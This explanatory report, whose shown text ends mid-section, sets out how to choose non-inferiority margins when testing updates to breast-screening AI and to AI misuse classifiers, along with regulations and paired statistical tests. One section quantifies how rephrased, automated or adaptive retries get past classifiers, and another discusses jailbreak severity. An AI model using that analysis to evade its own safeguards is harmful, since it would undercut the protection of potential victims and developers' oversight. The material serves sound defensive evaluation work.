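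The researchers would accept at most 20% more interval cancers, citing "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), gives the same reason. Accepting some risk for a large saving in work is sensible, but neither source explains why the limit should be 20% rather than 10% or 30%.

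MASAI also had an absolute safety limit. Standard screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could stop the trial if the AI group's rate fell to 3. Among the first 80,000 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table shows it beside ScreenTrustCAD's. A ratio above 1 favours the AI for cancers found, but a ratio below 1 favours it for interval cancers.

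| Comparison with two radiologists | Result | Ratio and 95% interval | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD: AI and one radiologist | 261 cancers found, against 250 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | Lower end above 0.85 |
| ScreenTrustCAD: AI alone | 246 cancers found, against 250 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | Lower end above 0.85 |
| MASAI: AI-supported reading | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | Upper end below 1.20 |

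All three passed, but MASAI passed only narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 15%. Applying the rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which is very few for such a large trial. If the two methods had been equally good, with about 93 cancers expected in each group, the trial would have had only about a 24% chance of passing. The researchers planned for at least 80% power, so they presumably expected the AI to reduce interval cancers.

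The MASAI trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), a press release from the maker of the AI system, announced a "12% reduction". The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and the p-value for a difference was 0.41. There was better evidence for higher sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. However, sensitivity can also rise when screening finds more slow-growing cancers that might never have caused harm, a concern Lång and colleagues raised after the AI group had 60 early, non-invasive cancers and the other group had 38.

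The 15% margin is much looser than MASAI's 20% margin because it limits the fall in cancers found, while MASAI's limits the rise in cancers missed. In MASAI's control group, screening found 73.8% of cancers and missed 26.2%. Finding 15% fewer would raise the share missed to 37.3%, an increase of 42%. MASAI's margin allowed an increase of 20%, which corresponds to finding only 7% fewer. A developer can likewise mistake a small margin on a classifier's recall for a strict one. If recall is 95%, a 5% relative fall nearly doubles the number of misses.

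ScreenTrustCAD could not measure how many cancers were missed in total. Only women flagged by at least one reader could have a biopsy, so a cancer that both radiologists and the AI missed did not appear in the results. The researchers could compare how many cancers each combination of readers found, but they could not calculate any combination's sensitivity.

A trial can fail even when its estimate shows an improvement. *PROTEUS*, a randomised trial of AI support for doctors reading heart ultrasound scans, measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI group scored 0.63 and the control group 0.55. The margin allowed a loss of 0.05, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the trial failed because it could not rule out a larger loss.

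### Agreeing on the criteria before the update exists

MASAI tested version 1.7 of its AI system, and a newer version was available by the time the final results appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on data from the Norwegian screening programme. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

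It is impractical to run a trial of 100,000 women for every software update. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions of the software on them and compare the results with the known outcomes.

In the US, makers of AI-enabled medical devices can ask FDA to approve a plan for future updates along with the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition, recommends that a plan have three parts. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for mammography software.

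| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The modifications that the maker intends to make | Retrain the model each year to read images from new types of scanner |
| How the maker will develop, validate and implement them, including the criteria for accepting them | Run both versions on a sealed set of mammograms from five hospitals. Release the new one only if the 95% interval rules out finding 3% fewer cancers or raising 5% more false alarms |
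| An assessment of their impact | The new version may miss more cancers in dense breast tissue, so the maker will report those results separately |

If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new marketing submission for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. In the invented example, software that also looked for lung disease would be outside the plan.

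The maker of a device proposes criteria that suit it, and FDA reviews them rather than prescribing one margin for every device. This is stricter than only fixing the margin before the test, because the maker commits to it before the new version exists and someone outside the company has checked it. The maker's plan should also specify which version to compare updates with, since small losses can add up if each update is compared only with the one before.

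### Are the margins justified?

M1 comes from data, but M2 is a matter of judgment. Drug companies complained that FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, and FDA did not provide a new definition in the final version. Outside the drug regulators, there is even less guidance. In a report on regulators' methods, YHEC (2020) found little on non-inferiority from the organisations that assess treatments for health systems, except in Germany.

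A margin is meant to let a new drug pass as non-inferior even when a superiority analysis of the same data would show that it is inferior, as in position D of the earlier drawing. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, argued that M2 leads to contradictions because it allows this.

EFSPI also warned that M2 could keep effective drugs off the market. A drug tested against a placebo only has to work, while one tested against an existing drug must also keep much of that drug's benefit. FDA answers that losing most of the old drug's effect would usually be unacceptable when the disease is serious enough to rule out a placebo.

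A more damaging criticism is that researchers choose whatever margin fits the number of participants they can afford. When two treatments are equally good, halving the margin requires about four times as many participants, so researchers have a strong incentive to choose a wide one. ScreenTrustCAD's researchers calculated that a 15% margin and 55,000 women would give them 87% power. On the same assumptions, a 10% margin would have required about twice as many women, and a 5% margin between six and seven times as many. A reader can't tell from the margin alone whether they chose it to keep the cost down.

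The best protection is a margin calculated from the harms and benefits. The European Polyp Surveillance trial tests whether people who have had bowel polyps removed can safely have less frequent follow-up examinations. Its designers accepted a rise of up to 0.50 percentage points in the ten-year risk of bowel cancer. Setting the margin where the healthy life lost to additional cancers equals the quality of life gained from fewer examinations would give 0.42 points. The trial would need about 40% more participants to use that stricter margin.

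Defenders of margins chosen to keep trials feasible reply that an ideal trial doesn't protect patients if nobody can run it. Readers can also apply their own stricter margin to the published confidence interval. In ScreenTrustCAD, the combination of AI and one radiologist would have passed even with a 5% margin. MASAI is harder to defend this way, because readers who would accept at most 15% more interval cancers can't conclude from its result that the AI was good enough.

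Researchers can reasonably consider cost when choosing among clinically acceptable margins, but cost can't justify a margin that allows an unacceptable loss. When the right margin would make a trial impossibly large, FDA and ICH E10 recommend considering a different design. For example, researchers can give every patient the standard treatment and add either the new drug or a placebo, which shows directly whether the new drug helps.

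## How large a worsening is acceptable when screening for harmful use of AI?

For a good classifier, the drug regulators' method would permit far too many extra misses. It is better to start by comparing the harm those misses would cause with the benefit of the update. The developer also has to decide whether to state the margin in percentage points or as a proportion of the old version's error rate.

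### Absolute and relative margins

The table compares an absolute margin of 1 percentage point with a relative margin of 20%.

| Old miss rate | Allowed by a 1-point margin | Allowed by a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Up to 21%, or 5% more misses | Up to 24% |
| 5% | Up to 6%, or 20% more misses | Up to 6% |
| 0.5% | Up to 1.5%, or three times as many misses | Up to 0.6% |

In every row, the 1-point margin allows one more miss per hundred harmful requests. That would be a good reason to use the same absolute margin everywhere if every miss did the same damage. But a developer who has brought a miss rate down to 0.5% has probably accepted many false flags to get there, because the harm is serious. Tripling the misses to 1.5% would then be a bad result, even though the rise is only 1 point.

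A relative margin is also less sensitive to how difficult the test items are. Suppose the old version misses 5% of the test items but only 1% of the harmful requests it receives in practice, because those are easier to catch. If an update increases misses by 20% in both settings, the miss rate rises by 1 percentage point in the test but only 0.2 points in practice.

To test a relative margin, the developer calculates an upper bound for the ratio of the two miss rates instead of their difference. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

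√((1 − p₀)/x₀ + (1 − p₁)/x₁),

where x₀ and x₁ are the numbers of misses. In the running example (again treating the two samples as separate), the ratio is 1.04 and the standard error is 0.136, so the upper bound is 1.04 × e^(1.645 × 0.136), or 1.30. The new version may be missing up to 30% more harmful requests, and it fails a 20% margin just as it failed the 1-point one.

Relative margins require more test items when error rates are low. Ruling out a 20% relative rise takes about ten times as many harmful items at a miss rate of 0.5% as at 5%.

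### Deriving a margin from costs

Let R be the number of false flags that would do as much harm as one miss. The update breaks even when

prevalence × R × (rise in miss rate) = (1 − prevalence) × (fall in false-positive rate).

In 1 million requests with 100 harmful ones, cutting the false-positive rate by 0.20 percentage points prevents about 2,000 false flags. If one miss is as bad as 500 false flags, this reduction would offset four more misses, or a rise of 4 percentage points in the miss rate.

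| One miss costs as much as | Extra misses per million requests at break-even | Break-even rise in the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 false flags | 4 | 4 points |
| 2,000 false flags | 1 | 1 point |
| 5,000 false flags | 0.4 | 0.4 points |
| 100,000 false flags | 0.02 | 0.02 points |

Choosing the 1-point margin in the running example therefore means treating one missed harmful request as about as bad as 2,000 false flags. A developer who thinks a miss is worse than that should use a smaller margin.

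The margin should be below the break-even point, since an update that only breaks even isn't worth releasing. The break-even point depends heavily on prevalence. If 1,000 requests per million were harmful instead of 100, the same saving would be spread over ten times as many harmful requests, and each break-even figure in the last column would be a tenth as large. R depends on what happens to flagged requests. If they go to a fallback model, users still get an answer, so a false flag does less harm than if the request were blocked, and R is higher.

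The reduction in false flags is also uncertain. The developer can allow for this by writing down R before the test and then testing the combined change in errors, with each miss counted as R false flags. In the running example, the update adds 0.2 misses and removes 2,000 false flags per million requests. With R at 500, the combined change is −1,900 with a standard error of about 720, so the upper bound is about −715 and the update passes. With R at 5,000, the combined change is −1,000, but the update fails because the uncertainty about misses counts for ten times as much, which raises the upper bound to about +4,800.

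### When the costs are catastrophic or disputed

The calculation depends on the average cost of a miss, which nobody can measure for the worst harms. Suppose a false flag costs a user 10 cents' worth of time, and one miss in 10 million contributes to a disaster costing $100 billion. The average miss then costs $10,000, as much as 100,000 false flags, and the break-even rise is 0.02 points. If only one miss in 100 million contributes to such a disaster, the break-even rise is 0.2 points. No test of the classifier could show which probability is closer to the truth.

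A margin of 0.02 points is also impractical, because the developer would need about 15 million harmful items per version to have an 80% chance of passing an update that left the miss rate at 5%.

Anthropic made a similar choice without publishing a cost ratio. It launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, and says it accepted the false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while refining the classifier, so launching with a strict classifier also gave people who weren't asking about biology earlier access. This is a good argument for starting strict, but it helps much less in deciding how many extra misses to accept when relaxing the classifier later.

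People who agree about the probabilities may still disagree about the costs. A toxicologist who can't use the best model may think that a false flag costs far more than 10 cents. A report can address this by giving the range of cost ratios for which the update passes. In the running example, the update passes the net-cost test if a miss costs less than about 1,200 times as much as a false flag. Readers can compare that figure with their own estimate of the ratio.

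A change can be acceptable on average and still be unfair, because the people it harms may not be the people it benefits. In the bowel polyp trial, the people who run a slightly higher risk of cancer also benefit from fewer examinations. When a developer relaxes a cyber classifier, its customers are interrupted less often and the developer may earn more, but the victims of any additional attack may never have used the product. A developer that counts only complaints, lost sales and damage to its reputation will set R too low. Even if R is right, the victims could reasonably ask why they should bear losses for someone else's convenience.

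### What happens when attackers try again

Someone whose request is flagged can rephrase it and send it again. If each attempt independently has probability p of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
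| 6% | 6% | 46% | 99.8% |

Raising the miss rate from 5% to 6% hardly matters against someone who tries 100 times, because the old version would almost certainly have missed at least one attempt too. Raising it from 0.5% to 1.5% roughly doubles that person's chance of getting at least one attempt through. A margin of 1 percentage point therefore does the most damage to classifiers that protect well against persistent attackers.

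When an attack needs help with several separate steps, a small rise in the miss rate can cause a much larger proportional rise in the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker needs answers to five different harmful requests and makes ten attempts at each. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of getting all five answers is about 1.0%. With a miss rate of 6%, it is about 2.1%, so a 20% rise in misses doubles the attacker's chance.

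All of these figures assume that attempts are independent. If they aren't, the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Sending identical text ten times to a classifier that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. More generally, some requests are more likely to get through than others, and this variation always makes the formula an overestimate. If half of all harmful requests have a 10% chance of passing and the other half have no chance, the average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of success in ten attempts falls from 40% to 33%.

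Attackers who learn from each refusal are more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by 2 points with each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 78%. If the developer closed an account after three flags, an attacker with a constant 5% chance per attempt would have only a 14% chance of succeeding overall, unless the attacker opened another account.

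The best test is to have attackers who can see the classifier's decisions make sequences of attempts against each version, and to compare the share of sequences that succeed. The developer can then also set a margin for how much that share may rise.

Jailbreaks are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposed method for grading them gives a lower ease-of-use score to those that need skilled prompting and many retries. Anthropic presents this criterion as a measure of human effort, which makes sense when a person has to write each attempt, but retries take much less effort if an attacker can automate them.

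### Setting margins by severity

A single margin for all harmful requests can hide a large increase in misses among the most dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 harmful test items ask for the most dangerous help, and an update raises the misses among them from 1 to 11. Their miss rate rises from 1% to 11%, but if nothing else changes, the overall miss rate rises by only half a percentage point, which is within a 1-point margin.

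Separate margins prevent this. Developers already sort requests by severity. Anthropic, for example, describes four categories in a follow-up post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The descriptions in the table are Anthropic's, but the margins are invented.

| Category | Example | What the classifier should do | Invented margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block all of it | 0.1 points more misses |
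| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block it, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users | 1 point more misses |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Report the change in the flag rate |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow it | 0.1 points more false positives |

The third row is awkward because Anthropic wants the classifier to block some of these requests and not others. The developer has to decide before the test whether a flag in that row counts as an error.

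A developer could instead weight each miss by severity and test the weighted total. Anthropic's post includes a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, one failure at level 4 would count as much as 125 at level 1. The scale grades jailbreak techniques rather than single requests, so a developer would need to adapt it. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak, and the weights would be at least as open to dispute as R.

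The draft scale does offer a useful way to estimate the harm from a miss, by counting only what an attacker gains beyond existing tools. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it before anyone else would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The harm from a miss can therefore fall as other tools improve, so a margin that was right for one update may be too strict for a later one.

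### Ceilings and zero tolerance

A non-inferiority test compares the new version only with the old one. If the old version misses 30% of harmful requests, a new version that misses 30.5% may pass, even if that rate is too high. A fixed limit on the new version's miss rate prevents this, as MASAI's minimum detection rate did for breast screening. It also keeps small losses over many updates from adding up to more than the limit allows.

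In the running example, the new version's miss rate is 5.2%, with an upper bound of 6.02%. It would pass a ceiling of 7% and narrowly fail one of 6%. Requiring both tests doesn't increase the risk of a wrong release, because a version that breaks either limit can be released only if it passes the test for that limit by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time.

A ceiling means little unless the developer specifies the test items. xAI, which makes the Grok models, once set a ceiling of 5% for the share of restricted queries that its models answered. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, points out that xAI did not specify whether this included jailbreaks. A model could easily stay under 5% on plain requests yet answer most of those written by skilled attackers. Even if the true rate against attackers were 5%, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have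 a 40% chance of at least one success, as the earlier table shows. The post calls such thresholds "near-meaningless", which seems fair for this one, but a ceiling tied to a demanding and clearly described set of attacks would be much more informative.

For the worst harms, a developer may want to tolerate no increase in misses. That sets the margin to zero, and the non-inferiority test becomes a superiority test. If the two versions are equally good, the new one will pass only about 5% of the time, however many items the developer tests. To pass reliably, the new version has to be better than the old one. With 2,000 harmful items per version and an old miss rate of 5%, it would need a true miss rate of about 3.4% to have an 80% chance of passing.

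Requiring an update to improve both error rates can be a sensible rule when the retrained model separates harmful from harmless requests better. The developer can then choose a lower threshold, giving up part of the reduction in false flags to catch more harm. An update made only to save computing costs would almost never pass under this rule.

Zero tolerance can also mean that the classifier must never miss a certain kind of request. No sample can establish this either. If a version misses none of 2,000 items, the upper bound for its miss rate is still 0.15%. But a developer can keep a fixed list of known dangerous requests and refuse to release any version that misses one of them. That rule is easy to check, though it guarantees nothing about requests that aren't on the list.

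### Anthropic's "safety margin" is something else

Anthropic uses "margin" in a different sense in its posts. Its "safety margin" is the set of probably harmless requests that it has its classifiers block in case a few are harmful. Anthropic says it made this set much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A larger safety margin makes a classifier more cautious, with more false positives and fewer misses, but a larger statistical margin lets a worse classifier pass the test. A developer that says it "increased the margin" could therefore mean that it became stricter or more lenient.

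An update that narrows the safety margin needs a non-inferiority test, and the test items have to match the update's purpose. Anthropic says that some jailbreaks only get requests in the safety margin past the classifier, and considers these jailbreaks minor. If a test set labelled requests in the margin as harmful, narrowing the margin would look like a rise in misses even if the classifier still caught everything dangerous. If the test set left those requests out, it could not show whether the few harmful ones now get through.

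### Do any laws or standards set a number?

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required social media, marketplaces and other online services that carry users' content to publish regular reports that include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). The law did not define "accuracy". In *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected that literal accuracy is unsuitable when one kind of content is much rarer than the other, and that the law did not specify which data to test on or which answers to treat as correct.

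Since July 2025, services have had to use the templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of moderation system. Very large platforms report twice a year and break the figures down by official EU language. Services must also describe how they calculated the figures. The miss rate and the false-positive rate appear only as examples of other indicators that a service may describe.

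These rules require platforms to report their figures but set no minimum level. A platform whose recall fell from 95% to 60% could comply by publishing both numbers. The templates also let each platform choose its test data, so a change in recall between two reports may come from a different test set. And the regulation asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but a platform can't calculate recall from removed content alone. It would also have to check a sample of what it left up.

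Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which their instructions must state, but it does not say what level is appropriate.

The UK has gone further by drafting official "minimum standards of accuracy" for software that detects terrorism and child sexual abuse material. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can order a platform to use accredited software of this kind. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) requires a score of at least 80 out of 100 for performance metrics, but the score grades the evidence in the developer's application rather than the software's accuracy. Each answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations and 0 if it is missing or misleading. If there were five questions on performance, four strong answers and one blank would earn 20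 of 25 points, a score of exactly 80. The developer must report a false-positive rate and other suitable measures, but the draft sets no maximum for any of them.

The draft also calls for procedures to maintain performance "across subsequent updates", which is close to a non-inferiority requirement but has no margin. Cyacomb, a company that responded to Ofcom's consultation, asked which changes would take a product outside its accreditation. *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) describes Ofcom's standards as "deliberately principles-based" so that they can cover both terrorism and CSEA content, since identifying terrorism content often requires judgments about context. Ofcom also declined to require particular test datasets or a fixed ratio of illegal to harmless items. The government published the final standards,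 *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), in September.

Ofcom has a point that a single error rate would suit some harms badly, but that is a reason to set a separate rate for each kind of harm. Without any set rates, an assessor can check that a developer tested an update carefully but has no basis for rejecting an update that made the software clearly worse.

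Developers could set a limit in their own frameworks, but none of these laws, standards or frameworks specifies how much worse an updated classifier may be than the one it replaces. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but its criteria for that decision contain no figure. xAI's earlier ceiling of 1 in 20 at least gave outsiders a number to criticise, but it limited the error rate itself, not the increase from one classifier to the next.

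### Who should set the margin?

A developer knows its traffic, classifier and user complaints better than anyone else, so it can reasonably set its own margin for ordinary harms such as spam, particularly if it publishes the margin and its reasons. But it has a conflict of interest when setting the margin for severe misuse, because it gains from fewer false flags while other people suffer most of the damage from misses.

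An agreement between companies would make it harder for one developer to win customers by tolerating more misses than its rivals. Anthropic is drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and hopes this work will lead to regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. But companies share an interest in lenient margins, and the likely victims of misuse have no vote in an industry group.

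Governments have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, since voters can hold them responsible. But they may lack the expertise to choose a figure for each classifier, and a figure written into law could soon become outdated. The FDA's approach to software updates in medical devices avoids much of this problem, because the company proposes the criteria and the regulator reviews them before the company makes the update. Governments already have some technical capacity. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards when the company updated Fable 5's cyber classifier.

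For catastrophic harms, the most defensible arrangement would be for the developer to propose the ceiling and the margin and run the test, and for a public authority to set the ceiling and approve the margin. The authority should also ask how many false flags the margin treats as equal in harm to one missed harmful request. In the running example, the developer would have to defend the claim that letting one harmful request through is no worse than 2,000 false flags.

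## How are two versions compared on the same test items?

In the running example, the developer ran both versions on the same 2,000 harmful items, so neither could have had an easier sample. An analysis that takes this into account has half the standard error of one that treats the versions as having separate samples. With the smaller standard error, the new version passes the 1-point margin that it failed in the separate-samples analysis.

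### The paired table

The developer sorts the harmful items by what each version did with them.

| | New version misses | New version catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version misses | a = 80 | c = 20 | 100 |
| Old version catches | b = 24 | 1,876 | 1,900 |
| Total | 104 | 1,896 | 2,000 |

The 80 items that both versions missed add the same amount to both miss rates, so they cancel out of d. The 1,876 items that both caught add nothing to either. Only the 44 discordant items matter:

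d = (b − c)/n,

where b is the number of items that only the new version misses, c is the number that only the old version misses, and n is the number of harmful items. Here d is (24 − 20)/2,000, or 0.2 percentage points, as before.

To find the standard error, give each item a score of +1 if only the new version misses it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is d. The average squared score is (b + c)/n, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − d². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of d:

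√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the example, the standard error is √(44 − 16/2,000)/2,000, or 0.33 points, compared with 0.70 for separate samples. The upper bound is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.33, or about 0.75 points, so the new version meets the 1-point margin. It would also pass at the stricter 2.5% level, where the bound is 0.85. The 90% interval, from −0.35 to 0.75, lies within 1 point of zero, so the developer could also claim equivalence.

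How much pairing helps depends on how often the two versions miss the same items. In the next table, the miss rates stay at 5.0% and 5.2% while the overlap changes.

| Missed by both | Only by the old version | Only by the new version | Standard error, in points | Upper bound for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 60 | 64 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 95 | 99 | 0.70 | 1.35 |

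In the last row, the overlap is about what we would expect by chance if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, so pairing gains nothing. A retrained classifier usually shares much with its predecessor, so a large overlap is likely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written at Anthropic to the statistics of language-model tests, calls the gain from pairing "free" because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

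The same calculation applies to the harmless items. Both versions flag 45 of the 20,000, only the old version flags 55, and only the new one flags 15. The change is (15 − 55)/20,000, or −0.20 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.042. The 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to −0.12, which is entirely below zero and so shows superiority. A developer who had planned to test the misses for non-inferiority and then the false positives for superiority could make both claims.

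With pairing, the update passes the net-cost test if a miss is less than about 2,450 times as bad as a false flag, up from about 1,200 without it. Pairing doesn't affect the test of whether the new version's own miss rate is below a ceiling, because that test doesn't involve the old version. The upper bound on that miss rate is still 6.02%.

Like the margin, the choice of a paired analysis belongs in the test plan.

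### Why McNemar's test answers a different question

The best-known test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which divides b − c by √(b + c). *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess medical AI, lists comparing two classifiers on one dataset among the test's standard uses. The null hypothesis is that the two versions have the same error rate, so the test has the same weakness as any other test for a difference. For the misses, it gives 4/√44, or 0.60, and a p-value of 0.55. This means only that a split of 24 to 20 would be unsurprising if each discordant item were equally likely to go either way.

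McNemar's test also doesn't use the number of items on which the versions agree. If the same 44 discordant items had come from a test of 200 harmful items instead of 2,000, the p-value would still be 0.55, but d would be 2 points and its upper bound about 7.5.

With many test items, McNemar's test can also give a significant result when the rise in the error rate is well within the margin, as in position D of the earlier drawing.

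*Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) describes a similar mistake in a trial where 44 patients tried two ways to disinfect contact lenses. Both methods worked for 43 patients, and only the older, heat-based method worked for the other. The original analysts tested for a difference, got a p-value of 0.5 and concluded that the methods were equivalent. But the methods gave different results for only one patient, so no such test could have found a difference, and Tango calls the inference "not acceptable".

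McNemar's test is still suitable for showing superiority. For the false positives it gives a p-value of about 0.000002.

### When very few items are discordant

The simple formula estimates the noise from the discordant items in the sample. If the sample contains few of them by chance, both d and its standard error look small, and the two errors reinforce each other.

Suppose the developer has 300 test items asking for the most dangerous kind of help. The new version misses one that the old version caught, and the versions agree on the rest. The simple formula puts the upper bound on the increase in the miss rate at 0.88 percentage points, which is within a 1-point margin. But a new version that really misses an extra 1% of these requests, and catches nothing that the old version missed, should fail the test at least 95% of the time. It would produce no more than one new miss in about 20%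 of tests, and the simple formula would pass it in each of those.

If there are no discordant items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as the formula for a single error rate does when there are no errors.

Tango's solution is a score test. Instead of estimating the noise from the observed counts alone, it calculates how much noise there would be if d were exactly M. The test statistic is

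z = (nM − (b − c)) / √(n(q₁ + q₀ − M²)),

where q₁ and q₀ are the most likely shares of items missed only by the new version and only by the old one, given the data and assuming that d equals M. They come from a quadratic equation:

q₁ = (B + √(B² − 8nC)) / 4n and q₀ = q₁ − M,

with B = b + c + (2n + b − c)M and C = bM(1 + M). The new version passes if z is above 1.645. To get an upper confidence bound, the developer finds the value of M at which z is exactly 1.645. An R function, *Tango asymptotic score CI paired 2x2*, computes the interval. With M set to zero, the score test becomes McNemar's test.

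In the running example, the most likely discordant counts under the null hypothesis are about 35 and 15, while the observed counts are 24 and 20. Using the null-hypothesis counts instead of the observed ones raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.012 and the upper bound from 0.75 to 0.77 points. The choice of method hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal for the 300 dangerous requests.

| Method | Upper bound for d, in points | With a 1-point margin |
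|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 0.88 | Pass |
| Bayesian, with a flat prior on the four cells of the table | 1.3 | Fail |
| Tango's score interval | 1.48 | Fail |
| Exact bound on newly missed items | 1.57 | Fail |

The exact bound in the last row relies on d being no larger than the share of requests that only the new version misses. With one such item in 300, the ordinary binomial distribution gives that share an upper limit of 1.57% with 95% confidence. The bound needs no normal approximation, but it doesn't account for harm that only the new version catches, so it is useful when c is close to zero and far too cautious otherwise. In the running example, the bound would be 1.7 points.

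Tango checked the score test in simulations with a margin of 10 percentage points and samples of 30 to 80 pairs. The test wrongly passed an inferior treatment in 3.6% to 5.3% of simulated trials, against a target of 5%. A test based on the simple formula did so in up to 18.7% of trials with 30 pairs and up to 8.7% with 80.

An interval described as "exact" can still be unreliable. Some methods calculate an exact interval for b/(b + c), the new version's share of the discordant items, and then convert it into an interval for d. These methods treat the number of discordant items as fixed, although it varies from sample to sample. In the worst of Tango's simulations, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true difference less than 40% of the time.

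Zhang and colleagues use a bound that is valid for any sample size and any pattern of results, but this generality makes it very loose. With 2,000 items, it would add about 5.5 points to the observed d. They acknowledge that bounds of this type don't take full advantage of pairing.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the "mid-p" form of McNemar's test over the usual exact form, which is too cautious. The mid-p form counts only half the probability of the observed result. If five discordant items went against the new classifier and one went in its favour, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.22 and the mid-p value 0.125. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares systems for labelling medical papers, switches to the mid-p form when there are fewer than 20 discordant items.

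It is reasonable to distrust the simple formula for non-inferiority at that point too. But the developer doesn't know in advance how many discordant items there will be, so it is easier to specify the score interval in the plan and use it however many there are. The contact lens trial shows why the plan should name one method. With a margin of 10 points, the new method passes by Tango's interval, which puts the upper bound for its disadvantage at 9.6, but fails by the exact bound on new failures, which puts it at 10.3.

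### How small is a small sample?

Miller's guide relies on the normal approximation, which it justifies for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many newer, specialised tests have only tens or hundreds of questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the mathematical result behind the normal approximation.) They simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals based on the normal approximation for a single model should have contained the true score 95% of the time but did so only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests.

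They found the same problem in paired comparisons. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test items, did no better, because any kind of disagreement missing from the sample is also missing from every resample. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis of the paired data, which worked well in their simulations even with very few questions.

For the misses in the running example, a flat prior on the four cells of the paired table gives a 99% probability that the miss rate did not rise by 1 point or more, up from 87% with separate samples. The probability that it rose at all is 72%. A flat prior acts like one imaginary item in each cell, so it has more influence when the counts are small. If there is only one real new miss, half of the apparent evidence about new misses comes from the prior.

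Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe. For safety classifiers, the number of items on which the two versions disagree is a better guide than the number of test items. Suppose a test has 2,000 harmful items, and the two versions agree on all but three, which the old one caught and the new one misses. The simple formula gives an upper bound of 0.29 percentage points on the increase in the miss rate, and Tango's interval gives 0.37. With a margin of 0.3 points, the new version would pass under the simple formula and fail under Tango's interval.

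### Ratios of miss rates

For a relative margin, the ratio of the two miss rates is (a + b)/(a + c). With paired data, the standard error of its logarithm is approximately

√((b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c))).

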